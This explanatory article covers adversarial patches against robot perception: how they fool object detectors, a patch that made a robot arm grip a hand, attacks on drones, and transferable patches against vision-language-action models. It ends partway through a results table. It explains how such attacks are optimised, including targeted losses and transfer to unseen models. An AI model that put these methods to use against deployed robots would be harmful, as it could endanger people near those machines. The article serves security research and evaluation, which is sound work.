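# Adversarial patches against robot perception, and what safety certification leaves untested

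## How a patch fools a detector, and how accuracy is measured

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern optimised to make a computer vision model err when the pattern is in view. It is usually a printed sticker, a sheet of card or a piece of clothing, and a passer-by may take it for abstract art. The attacker only has to place the pattern in the scene and does not need to touch the camera or the software.

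Research on patches began with image classifiers and surveillance cameras and has since reached robots. Object detectors, which find people and things in images, are now used in robotics, driving and surveillance, according to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026). In one experiment, a patch caused a robot arm to grip a human hand. Machines that work near people often need safety certification, an assessor's finding that a product meets a safety standard or law. Engineers designed most of the certification system around chance faults, such as a broken sensor or a crashed program. An attacker who searches for a pattern that defeats the camera is a different kind of hazard, and whether a published accuracy figure accounts for such an attacker depends on how the developers measured accuracy.

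### From an image to a decision

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "cup") and a confidence score. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how one popular detector, YOLOv2, does this. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times smaller in each dimension, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels becomes 13 by 13 cells. Each cell holds five candidate boxes, for a total of 845. For each candidate, the network outputs a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class.

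Most of those candidates cover floor, wall or a fragment of something. As a last step, ordinary code drops every candidate that scores below a fixed threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes cover the same object, it keeps only the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression. The robot's control program receives only the boxes that remain. An attacker can therefore hide a person without pushing the score to zero. With a threshold of 0.40, lowering the person's best score from 0.41 to 0.39 is enough.

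Other detectors produce the same kind of list in different ways. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each one. DETR, which uses the transformer architecture also used in language models, outputs its boxes directly and needs no non-maximum suppression. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN are harder to attack than one-stage detectors, because each of their features draws on a smaller part of the image.

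Evaluators usually compare a detector's box with the object's true box by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and 0.5 is a common pass mark. Research papers tend to report mean average precision, as *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) does. This score combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) over many confidence thresholds. A working robot runs at one threshold, so for a safety question it is simpler to fix that threshold and count correct scenes. A scene is correct if every person in it has an accurate enough box labeled "person" and no such box appears where there is no person.

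### Four ways to fail

A patch can hide an object, invent one, give a real object the wrong label or put its box in the wrong place. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) treats hiding, inventing and mislabelling as separate attack goals, and each involves changing different detector outputs. An attacker hides a person by lowering the objectness score of every candidate box that covers the person, and invents one by raising objectness scores over empty floor. A mislabelling attack changes the class scores without changing the boxes.

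*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) found that patches designed to shift a box sideways needed more area than patches that only change a label. An attack counted as successful if no box of the correct class overlapped the object by 0.5 or more. Some attacks in that comparison succeeded by making the box vanish, so the categories are not always distinct in practice.

For a robot that must stop when somebody comes near, some of these errors are more dangerous than others. The robot keeps moving if the patch hides the person, or if it changes the label from "person" to "teddy bear" and the stop rule responds only to people. A shifted or shrunken box can distort the estimate of the person's distance. A false detection of a person stops the robot unnecessarily, which costs money but is seldom dangerous in itself. Nguyen and colleagues add that an attack can create so many false boxes that non-maximum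 suppression slows down and the detector's output arrives late.

### Finding the pattern

When developers train a detector, they adjust the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. A patch attack turns this around. The attacker freezes the weights and adjusts the colours of the patch until the outputs go wrong. In general form, the attacker looks for

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\Big[L\big(f(A(p,x,l,t))\big)\Big]$$

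Here $p$ is the pattern, $x$ a scene from a large collection of images, $l$ a position in the scene, and $t$ a change of viewing conditions such as a rotation, a different size or dimmer light. The operation $A$ applies the change to the patch and pastes it into the scene, and $f$ is the detector. The loss $L$ is small when the detector makes the error the attacker wants; for hiding people, it can be the highest objectness score in the image. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of $x$, $l$ and $t$. In each round, the attacker's program pastes the current pattern into a batch of scenes, computes how a small change to each patch pixel would alter the loss, and adjusts the pixels to lower the loss.

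The averaging lets a printed pattern still work when a camera views it. The detector never receives the exact pixels in the attacker's file, because ink shifts the colours, the sheet hangs at an angle and the lens adds noise and blur. Suppose a delicate pattern cuts a person's score from 0.90 to 0.05 in one exact pose but leaves it at 0.85 in nine others, while a sturdy pattern cuts it to 0.30 in all ten. Optimising for the one pose favours the delicate pattern, but optimising for the average favours the sturdy one, because its mean score is 0.30 rather than 0.77. At a threshold of 0.40, the sturdy pattern hides the person in all ten poses and the delicate one in only one. Because the program draws new conditions in every round, adjustments that help in one pose and hurt in the next cancel out, while those that help in most poses accumulate.

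*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) named this method Expectation Over Transformation. Earlier adversarial images often lost their effect after a slight change of angle or light. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier output the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of the views and a correct label in 0.9%, compared with 70.0% correct for the unaltered images. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface colouring. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier output "rifle" 82 times and a kind of turtle twice. For a baseball, it output the target label, "espresso", in 59 of 100 photographs, so the effect varies considerably between objects.

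The averaging covers only the conditions that the attacker included. Athalye and colleagues could only approximate real lighting, camera noise and printing errors, but found the approximation close enough. Thys and colleagues always centred their patch on the person during optimisation, and it failed mostly in images where it sat off-centre. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that a patch far from the camera fills few pixels, so neighbouring colours blend and fine detail is lost. Attackers therefore often add penalties to the loss, one for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

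The patch emerged as a distinct kind of attack in 2017. Most earlier attacks made changes too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made no attempt to hide the change and replaced a whole region of the image. Their classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker beside the fruit, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, was far less effective. Brown and colleagues expected that an object detector would label the sticker a toaster and handle the rest of the picture normally. *DPatch* (2018) confirmed that the classifier patch failed against Faster R-CNN, which classifies about 20,000 regions per image, and introduced a patch that worked by attacking boxes and labels together.

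*PBCAT* (2025) credits Thys and colleagues with the first physically realisable patches against person detectors. People are a harder target than the stop signs of earlier work because they differ in clothing, size and posture. At a threshold of 0.4, a patch that lowered objectness cut recall from 100% to 26.46%, while a square of random noise cut it to 87.14%. Recall started at 100% only because the researchers treated the detector's own output on clean images as the truth. A patch that lowered only the "person" score cut recall to 77.58%. The researchers also filmed printed patches but reported no count, so the footage shows that the effect can survive printing but not how often it does.

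### What the attacker knows and may change

A claim that a detector withstands patches means little without a description of the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this description a threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

For patches, the attacker's goals are the four failures above. In *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues express the attacker's capabilities as a set of images, $\mathcal{A}(x)$. It contains every image that the attacker can produce from scene $x$ by choosing one region of limited size and filling it with anything. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows more than $10^{18{,}000}$ patterns at each position. The size limit matters in robotics because, as Xiang and colleagues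 point out, most provable defences assume a single small patch, covering for instance 2% of the image, and a patch fills more of the frame as a vehicle approaches it.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. It distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and may at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between them. Black-box conditions are common outside the laboratory. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports that many deployed detectors expose only their scores, and presents an attack designed for that situation.

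A transfer attack requires less knowledge of the target. The attacker optimises the patch on a substitute model and then reuses it on the real target, in the hope that the two share a weakness. Success varies, and the patches that Thys and colleagues made for YOLOv2 transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common remedy, optimising one pattern against several substitute models at once. The threat model of Bagley and colleagues combines a white-box design phase with a test on detectors that the attacker has never examined.

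Testers have good reason to begin with the white-box case even if real attackers will know less. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A detector that survives every white-box attack also survives every black-box attack under the same limits, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues also insist on adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the specific defence, and regard tests without them as "of very limited utility". In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe a model that lost almost no accuracy against a transfer attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

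### Five accuracy figures

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be $n$ scenes, and write $f(x)=y$ when the detector's output for image $x$ is correct in the sense above. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The allowed set $\mathcal{A}(x_i)$ includes the unaltered scene because an attacker can choose to do nothing.

Clean accuracy is the share of correct outputs with no attack:

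$$\text{Clean}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Random-noise accuracy is the share of correct outputs when chance selects the disturbance from a stated distribution $Q$:

$$\text{Random}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Pr_{x'\sim Q(x_i)}[f(x')=y_i]$$

Worst-case accuracy counts a scene only if the output is correct for every image the threat model allows:

$$\text{Worst}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \min_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

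Attack-tested accuracy replaces the full set with $\mathcal{K}(x_i)$, the comparatively few images that the testers' attacks produced:

$$\text{Tested}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \min_{x'\in\mathcal{K}(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i],\qquad \mathcal{K}(x_i)\subseteq\mathcal{A}(x_i)$$

Certified accuracy counts a scene only if somebody has a mathematical proof for it:

$$\text{Certified}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{proof that } f(x')=y_i \text{ for all } x'\in\mathcal{A}(x_i)\big]$$

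Terms vary between papers. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) uses "adversarial robustness" to mean that no failing input exists, and "adversarial accuracy" for the weaker condition that one particular attack finds none. For random disturbances, Zhao's *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula that checks only whether the output stays the same as on the untouched image, whereas accuracy also requires the output to be correct.

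The order follows from the definitions. A valid proof exists only for scenes that really are safe, so certified accuracy cannot exceed worst-case accuracy. A minimum over a few images cannot be lower than a minimum over all of them, so attack-tested accuracy cannot fall below worst-case accuracy. The untouched scene belongs to the allowed set, and so do the random disturbances if $Q$ stays inside it, which gives

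$$\text{Certified}\ \le\ \text{Worst}\ \le\ \text{Tested, Random and Clean}$$

To illustrate the gaps, suppose a camera watches a robot's work area, and there are five test scenes with one person in each. The attacker may put up one of 100 stickers or none, so a tester can try every option. The random test picks one of the 100 stickers with equal probability. The attack is a quick search that tries only some of them.

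| Scene | Correct without sticker | Stickers that cause an error | Quick search finds an error | Proof exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Person close, good light | yes | 0 of 100 | no | yes |
| B. Person at mid-distance | yes | 0 of 100 | no | no |
| C. Person bending down | yes | 1 of 100 | no | no |
| D. Person far away | yes | 3 of 100 | yes | no |
| E. Person half behind a crate | no | 100 of 100 | yes | no |

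Clean accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Random-noise accuracy is (1 + 1 + 0.99 + 0.97 + 0) / 5, or 79.2%. The quick search finds no sticker that fools the detector on A, B or C, so attack-tested accuracy is 60%. The detector is correct under every possible sticker only on A and B, so worst-case accuracy is 40%. The proof method succeeds only on A, so certified accuracy is 20%.

Small changes to the table can reorder some of the accuracy figures. If ten of the stickers happened to make the half-hidden person in scene E easier to detect, random-noise accuracy would rise to 81.2% and overtake clean accuracy. If the quick search missed the error in scene D, attack-tested accuracy would be 80%, so a weak attack can produce a higher figure than stickers picked at random. Worst-case accuracy stays at 40% in both cases.

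With real images, nobody can test everything in the allowed set, so the worst-case accuracy is unknown. Attacks give an upper bound on it and proofs give a lower bound, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe in *SoK*. In the example, a tester without the third column would know only that the answer lies between 20% and 60%. The upper bound can be far too high. Uesato and colleagues re-examined a published defence that scored 75% under the attacks in its original evaluation, and a stronger attack reduced that to 0%. The lower bound can be too low, because a scene without a proof may be vulnerable, like C, or safe, like B, with a proof method too coarse to show it. Li and colleagues note that a method that can always determine whether a scene is safe has to solve an NP-complete problem, for which no efficient general algorithm is known, and that such methods do not scale to networks of ordinary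 size. *LipSSD* (2026) describes certified defences for object detectors as still at an early stage.

Which figure matters depends on whether the threat model includes an opponent. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary in benign surroundings, because reliability depends on failures being rare enough, and a random-noise figure measures that directly. The argument is sound for dust, glare and sensor noise. It fails when someone can choose the sticker, because in scene C that person will put up the one sticker in a hundred that causes a failure.

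### Two meanings of "certification"

The "certified" in certified accuracy refers to a robustness certificate, which is a proof that one model's output for one image cannot change under a stated set of input changes, called the threat model. The certificate is not an assessor's approval, and a mathematician can check it without seeing the robot. Some methods give proofs with a small, known probability of error; Li and colleagues give 99.9% as an example confidence level.

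For safety certification, an assessor examines the whole product, including the sensors, wiring, brakes, stopping distance and instructions for use, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable under a standard such as IEC 61508. That standard grades safety functions by how reliably they must work. A safety function is the part of a machine that prevents injury, for instance by stopping it when a person comes near. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and that no measurement on the model alone can establish it.

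A robot can have either kind of certification without the other. A robot arm behind a fence with an interlocked gate may pass its safety assessment even though its vision model has no robustness certificate for any image, because the gate prevents the injury. A detector with high certified accuracy may be installed in a robot whose brakes are too weak to stop it in time. Xiang and colleagues hope that provable robustness will become a standard for designing AI-powered vehicles. They acknowledge that existing proofs cover only part of the perception software, and they leave open whether a proof for the complete driving system would be easier or harder to obtain.

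## A patch that made a robot arm grip a hand

In a laboratory test, a printed patch on a card caused an industrial robot arm to close its gripper on the hand of the person holding the card. Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, describe it as the first adversarial patch, to their knowledge, to succeed against a real industrial system. Most earlier tests ended with a wrong bounding box on a photograph or video, while in this test the wrong box also had to make a control program move a machine.

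### The card picker

The arm was a UR10e from Universal Robots, which has six rotating joints and is used in factories for assembly, inspection and handling. It is a collaborative robot, or cobot, which shares a workspace with people. The card-picking system began as an industrial company's case study, shown at a 2019 industry conference. It had one camera near the base, another on top of the gripper, and a YOLOv3 object detector with a single class, "card".

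A person starts the system by waving at the base camera. The gripper camera then films the card, and the detector returns a box. Software reduces the box to the card's centre and compares each new centre with the previous ones. The arm follows the centre while it moves. Once the centre has stayed in place for two seconds, the arm stops and the gripper closes. The detector switches off at that moment, so no later image can correct the decision.

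Jia and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the detector's structure and parameters, and how the software turned boxes into commands. The attacker could stick a pattern on the card but could not alter any code. The researchers justified this threat model by noting that the detector and the decision software ran on computers outside the arm's well-protected controller, which safety rules for industrial robots restrict operators from modifying. They reported no black-box trials, so the results do not show what a visitor with a printed card and no inside knowledge could achieve.

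### Moving a box instead of hiding it

To hide the card, an attacker would only need to lower the detector's scores for it. To make the gripper close on the hand, the attacker must suppress the box around the card, produce a box around the hand, and give that box the label "card". *DPatch* had already attacked boxes and labels together, but Jia and colleagues point out that such methods don't let the attacker control where the mislabelled object appears.

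The patch is harder to optimise because the detector's last step selects a single box. A small change to the patch usually leaves that selection unchanged, until at some point the output jumps to a different box, so the final position alone doesn't show which way to adjust the colours. YOLOv3 also searches at three scales, with a total of 3,549 grid cells for a 416 by 416 pixel image, and a card suppressed at one scale may still produce a box at another.

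The researchers' answer was to work with the scores of all relevant cells, not just the winner. In simplified form, the loss for one image is

$$L=\sum_{i\in C}(o_i+c_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{\sum_{j\in H}(o_j+c_j)}$$

Here $o$ is a cell's objectness score and $c$ is its score for the class "card". $C$ contains the cells where both scores exceed their thresholds, which is where the detector finds a card. $H$ contains the cells with high objectness but a low card score, which in these images should cover the hand. Lowering the card's scores shrinks the first term, and raising the hand's scores shrinks the second. If the hand's total rises from 0.5 to 1, the second term falls from 2 to 1. The full version also weights the cells by how far their scores lie from the thresholds.

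This loss cannot raise the hand's scores if no cell over the hand exceeds the objectness threshold, because $H$ is then empty. In some test images the detector did not register the hand as an object at all, and the patch could not change that. The researchers suspected lighting, or a background that resembled the hand. The two aims also competed. Using both scores for both regions suppressed detection of the card most thoroughly but did not reliably put a box on the hand. A version that used only the card's objectness and the hand's class score achieved the intended result more often.

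### Getting past the control program

The control software discarded low-confidence detections and closed the gripper only after the coordinates had been stable for two seconds. Both filters are sensible protections against random errors. If the camera delivers 30 images per second and a random fault puts the box on the hand in 90% of them, independently each time, the probability of 60 such errors in a row is $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.2%. But a patch is present in every image, so the errors it causes are not independent, and the same wrong box can persist for the full two seconds.

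Jia and colleagues built both filters into the optimisation by including the confidence threshold in the loss and fixing the target location so that the false coordinates would stay constant. They trained on 50 images of different cards, held by different people at various angles and distances, and tested on 30 more. During training they pasted the patch at random positions, more often in the central third, and varied its size by up to 20%. They also scanned printed patches and corrected the design for differences between the digital file and the print. They estimated that a ten-second video would give an attacker enough training images.

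Patches optimised on a computer often lose their effect when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested patches made with the default settings of a standard software library. Across five objects, the printed patches lowered YOLOv3's average confidence only from 0.96 to 0.88.

A patch can disrupt the robot's work even if it doesn't keep the detector fixed on a false position. In some trials the detector drew the correct box around the card, but the gripper still could not pick it up. According to Jia and colleagues, this was probably because the predicted centre kept changing, which the delay between camera and gripper made worse. The two-second rule then prevents a wrong grip, but it also stops the robot from doing its job.

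Self-driving software often uses a more elaborate filter, a tracker that follows each object over time. It starts a track only after detections in several consecutive images and deletes it only after several misses. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attack on the detector alone needs a 98% success rate over 60 consecutive images to have a significant effect. Its attack also exploits the tracker. For a few images, the patch replaces the box around a vehicle with a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the new box to the same vehicle and calculates that it is moving sideways, and the false track can continue after the detector's error ends. A vehicle in the lane then seems to leave it, or one at the roadside seems to pull out. With the patch on the back of a real car, the attack succeeded in 77.5% of cases on average. The resulting collisions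 and emergency stops occurred only in a simulator.

The effect of a detector's error depends on the rest of the machine. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn that perception errors can pass into planning and control and grow there, because few systems have a human check in between. Errors can also fade before they change what the machine does. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a pedestrian carried a patch designed to produce false stop signs. In one set of runs, the driving agent reported an average of 18.2 stop signs and 3.5 pedestrians, yet a single patch-carrying pedestrian never caused the car to stop.

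### Forty trials on the arm

Jia and colleagues tested untargeted patches, meant to move the detected centre anywhere else, and targeted patches, meant to move it onto the hand.

| Test | Untargeted patch | Targeted patch |
|---|---|---|
| Success on digital images | 30 of 30 (100%) | 7 of 30 (23.33%) |
| Success on the arm | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

The 100% figure for digital images counts any shift above zero as a success. The smallest shift was half a pixel in an image 2,000 pixels wide, which would make no difference to a gripper. The average shift was 445 pixels, but this includes cases where the detector found nothing. Values above 1,000 usually meant that the software had returned the corner of the image as a default after a failed detection. The targeted figure is more informative because the detected centre had to land on the hand to count.

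For the arm, the paper combines the two results into an overall success rate of 57.5%, or 23 of 40 trials. It defines success as the robot hitting the hand while gripping, but for untargeted patches, success probably meant any wrong grip position. The paper also reports a "fooling rate", the share of trials in which the patch misled the system in any way, of 100% for targeted patches and 95% overall. These rates imply that untargeted patches misled the system in 18 of 20 trials, the same number that were counted as successes. If the stated definition applied to those trials too, the untargeted patches hit the hand far more often than the patches designed to do so.

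If so, 57.5% averages two different events and depends on how many trials of each kind the researchers chose to run. With 30 untargeted and 10 targeted trials at the same rates, it would have been about 74%. The five hits in 20 targeted trials are the relevant result for the risk to a person. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 49%. The paper also reports no trials with an ordinary printed picture on the card, so it does not show how many of the missed grips came from the optimised pattern and how many from covering part of the card.

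### What the 14 safety functions did

The UR10e came with 14 built-in safety functions, including an emergency stop and limits on joint position, joint speed, power and force. Jia and colleagues judge these functions useful against accidents but "insufficient for deliberate attacks". They are partly right, because the functions they list respond to speed, force, position or a stop signal, and a slow, gentle grip in the wrong place stays within every limit. None of them compares the gripper's target with the position of a hand. Assessors rate such functions by how reliably they act when needed, and nothing in the experiment suggests that any of them malfunctioned.

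The researchers write that the same functions protect people from severe harm, which is why people could take part in the trials. The paper mentions no injuries and gives no measurement of the force on the hand. The experiment is evidence that a patch can cause unwanted contact, but whether that contact injures someone depends on what the robot is holding. A cobot that hands over cards is fairly harmless at limited force, but one holding a blade or a hot part may not be.

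The researchers suggest that a filter for detecting hands could weaken the attack, though only in tasks where hands are what is at risk. They did not try to camouflage the patch, so an attentive operator might notice it before the robot moved.

### Later tests on drones and vehicles

The card picker is now dated. YOLOv3 is several generations old, and much of the research on robot arms has turned to models that convert images directly into movements. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) attacks these models. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that flat patches lose much of their effect on wrist-mounted cameras, because the viewpoint changes as the arm moves. The card picker's camera also moved with the gripper, but because of its two-second rule, the view was nearly still when the system made its decision.

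Newer detectors are still vulnerable to adversarial patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that patches optimised on YOLOv9 cut that detector's mean average precision to 6.95% on a set of pedestrian images. Printed patches can also still cause position errors. In a small trial in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, YOLOv5 mislabelled a bottle in two of four set-ups and drew a wrong box in the other two, once with a confidence of 0.81, which is high enough to pass a confidence filter.

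The closest successor to the arm experiment involves drones that follow a person. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, attacked a single-object tracker, which follows one chosen target instead of listing everything in view. Many such drones judge distance by the size of the box and fly forward when it shrinks. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracker lock onto a small part of it. If the drone starts at distance $d_0$, it should stop at

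$$d=\lambda\, r\, d_0$$

where $\lambda$ is the umbrella's size relative to the person and $r$ is the size of the false box relative to the umbrella. With an umbrella 0.6 times the person's height and a box half the umbrella's size, a drone that starts at 12 metres would approach to 3.6 metres. The error feeds itself, because at close range the camera resolves finer detail and the pattern can shrink the box further.

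Xie and colleagues first tested their own drone, which a researcher carried by hand towards the umbrella until the box had regained its original size. They then flew each of three commercial drones ten times, without access to the drones' software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting at 12 metres, came within 9 metres (net-gun range) in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never close enough to crash. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which follow at about 2 metres, came within half a metre, the researchers' criterion for a crash, in six and eight flights respectively. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones, which suggests that the pattern mattered and not just the umbrella in front of the person. According to UC Irvine (2026), the team reported the weakness to both manufacturers.

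Drones can also carry the patch. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, mounted patches on one flying robot to lure away a second that was supposed to follow a person. The second robot estimated the person's position directly from the image, without a separate detector. The attack in *Banshee* (2026) uses sound instead of a patch to disturb the camera's stabiliser. It made the built-in tracker of a closed commercial drone switch to a different target in 60% of in-flight attempts.

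Tests on the ground have mostly used the vehicle as a moving camera mount. For *SwitchPatch* (2025), researchers put cameras on a small unmanned vehicle and drove it on a closed campus road towards a car with a patch on its rear. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a patch on a sheet of A4 paper while a car with a camera approached. With a blank sheet, the YOLOv4-tiny detector's confidence stayed above 0.9. With the patch, the detector missed the person continuously for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until contact. The car's average speed was therefore below 2 metres per second, which is slow for a car but realistic for a warehouse robot. The researchers analysed video, and the detector did not control the brakes.

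## One patch against many robot control models

Many newer robots use a single trained network in place of the card picker's separate detector and control program. The network produces no boxes for an attacker to hide or shift, but a patch can still change what the arm does. A patch optimised on one network can also disrupt others that the attacker has never examined.

### From box scores to internal features

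A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns movement commands. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the widely used OpenVLA model as a chain of four parts. A vision encoder converts each small tile of the image into a list of numbers, called features. A projector converts the features into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model combines them with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into a command, typically seven numbers that specify how the arm and gripper should move.

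A world action model also learns to predict how the scene will change as the robot acts. Some of these models predict the upcoming images before computing a movement. Others, such as FastWAM, learn from video prediction during training but can skip that step when the robot runs. Both types work in a loop in which the robot carries out a few commands, the cameras deliver new images, and the model computes the next commands. A wrong movement therefore changes the scene that the model uses to compute the next movement.

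A detector's objectness score means the same thing in every image. A robot control model has no equivalent, because the correct command changes with the task and from moment to moment. An attacker can push the commands away from the correct ones, but this requires access to the action head, which differs between models. The attacker can instead target the features inside the network, by searching for a pattern that makes them as different as possible from the features of the same scene without a patch. This doesn't require knowing the correct command. Developers also build many models on the same public encoders, so a pattern that distorts the features in one model may do the same in another.

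These models also process language, so an attacker could hold up a sign with a written command, using readable words instead of an optimised pattern.

### Patches that transfer

Early attacks were white-box and targeted the model's commands. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), one patch maximised the difference between the model's command and the correct one, and caused an average failure rate of 100%. Lu and colleagues later repeated the attack on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tabletop tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). OpenVLA completed 76.5% of attempts with no patch, 71.7% with a patch of random noise, and none with the strongest version of the optimised patch.

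These patches often resembled the robot's own gripper. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, examined the encoder's output and found a likely reason. At the patch's location, the encoder produced features like those of a second robot arm.

The early patches lost much of their effect on other models. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate descendant of OpenVLA, completed 98.25% of attempts without a patch and between 41% and 69% with the older patches. UPA-RFAS, which Lu and colleagues published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, reduced the completion rate to 5.75%. Its patch displaces the features the model computes from the image, draws the model's attention away from the relevant objects, and makes its own features resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left" instead of the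 actual instruction.

The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect transfer. Suppose the target model's features are approximately a linear function of the substitute model's features, described by a matrix $A$. If the patch moves the substitute's features by $\Delta z$, it moves the target's features by $\Delta g$, where

$$\|\Delta g\|\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|-\varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the part that $A$ does not capture can change. With a factor of 0.5, a displacement of 10 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the target's features must move by at least 4. The researchers found that a linear function explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. The inequality guarantees only that the features move, not that the robot fails. On π0, which has a different architecture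 and training data, UPA-RFAS lowered the robot's success rate only from 92% to 86%.

Later attackers needed even less access. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a black-box attack that wraps a pattern around a sphere in the robot's workspace and improves the pattern using only the model's outputs. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a patch using only a public vision encoder and six images from a single task. Their patch cut FastWAM's success rate on LIBERO from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch of the same size cut it to 81.45%. Without further optimisation, their patch also cut the success rates of two versions of another world action model, DreamWAM, to 1.45% and 1.00%. On a second benchmark, a patch made in the same way cut the success rate of a model called Motus from 86.62% to 10.60%.

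The TAPDreamer patch covered about 6.5% of the input but altered features across the whole image. An attention step in the encoder allows information from each part of the image to affect the features of every other part. Before that step, less than 1% of the change in the features lay outside the patch area; afterward, about 71% did. With a random patch, the share stayed below 1%.

But the attack was very sensitive to position. The researchers inserted the patch into a fixed block of pixels in one corner of one camera's image. When they moved the same patch to the other three corners, FastWAM's success returned to between 93.5% and 95%. A patch printed on paper and placed in a room would not stay in the same pixels if the camera moved. The paper also reports trials on a real arm in which FastWAM's success fell from 92% to zero, but according to its ethics statement, all experiments took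 place in simulation with edited input images. The real-arm figure is hard to rely on until the researchers resolve that contradiction.

### One pattern, five models

*One Patch, Many Policies*, from November 2026, treats the patch as an object in the scene, a 25-centimetre square sheet that lies on the table under an object the robot has to handle. "Policy" is the usual term in robotics for a model that chooses a robot's actions.

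The simulated robot has one camera overlooking the table and another on its wrist. For each camera, the optimisation program calculates where the sheet's four corners fall in the image and warps the pattern to fit between them. It then uses the distance to each surface to remove the parts of the sheet that an object or the arm covers. Both cameras therefore see the same sheet from different angles, even as the wrist camera moves. A moving wrist camera weakened the flat patches in *Beyond the Patch*.

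The researchers optimised the pattern on FastWAM alone, with full access to its internals. Just before FastWAM produces its commands, it holds 32 lists of numbers, which a last step converts into 32 movements. Let $h_c$ be all these numbers for the clean scene and $h_p$ the same numbers with the patch in place. One version of the patch maximises the cosine distance

$$D_C=1-\frac{h_p\cdot h_c}{\|h_p\|\,\|h_c\|}$$

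which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A second version maximises the relative size of the difference, $\|h_p-h_c\|/\|h_c\|$. If a patch merely doubled every number, the first distance would stay at 0 and the second would be 1. Each version took 8,000 rounds of adjustment. In every round, the program drew one moment from each of the ten Long tasks and averaged over them, with random changes to the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast.

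The team then placed the patch in the simulator and tested it on FastWAM and four models that had played no part in the optimisation. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, and OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are vision-language-action models. Each model attempted each of the 40 LIBERO tasks ten times, which gives 400 episodes per condition. As a control, the team put a random pattern on the same sheet in the same places.

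| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised, relative size | Optimised, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
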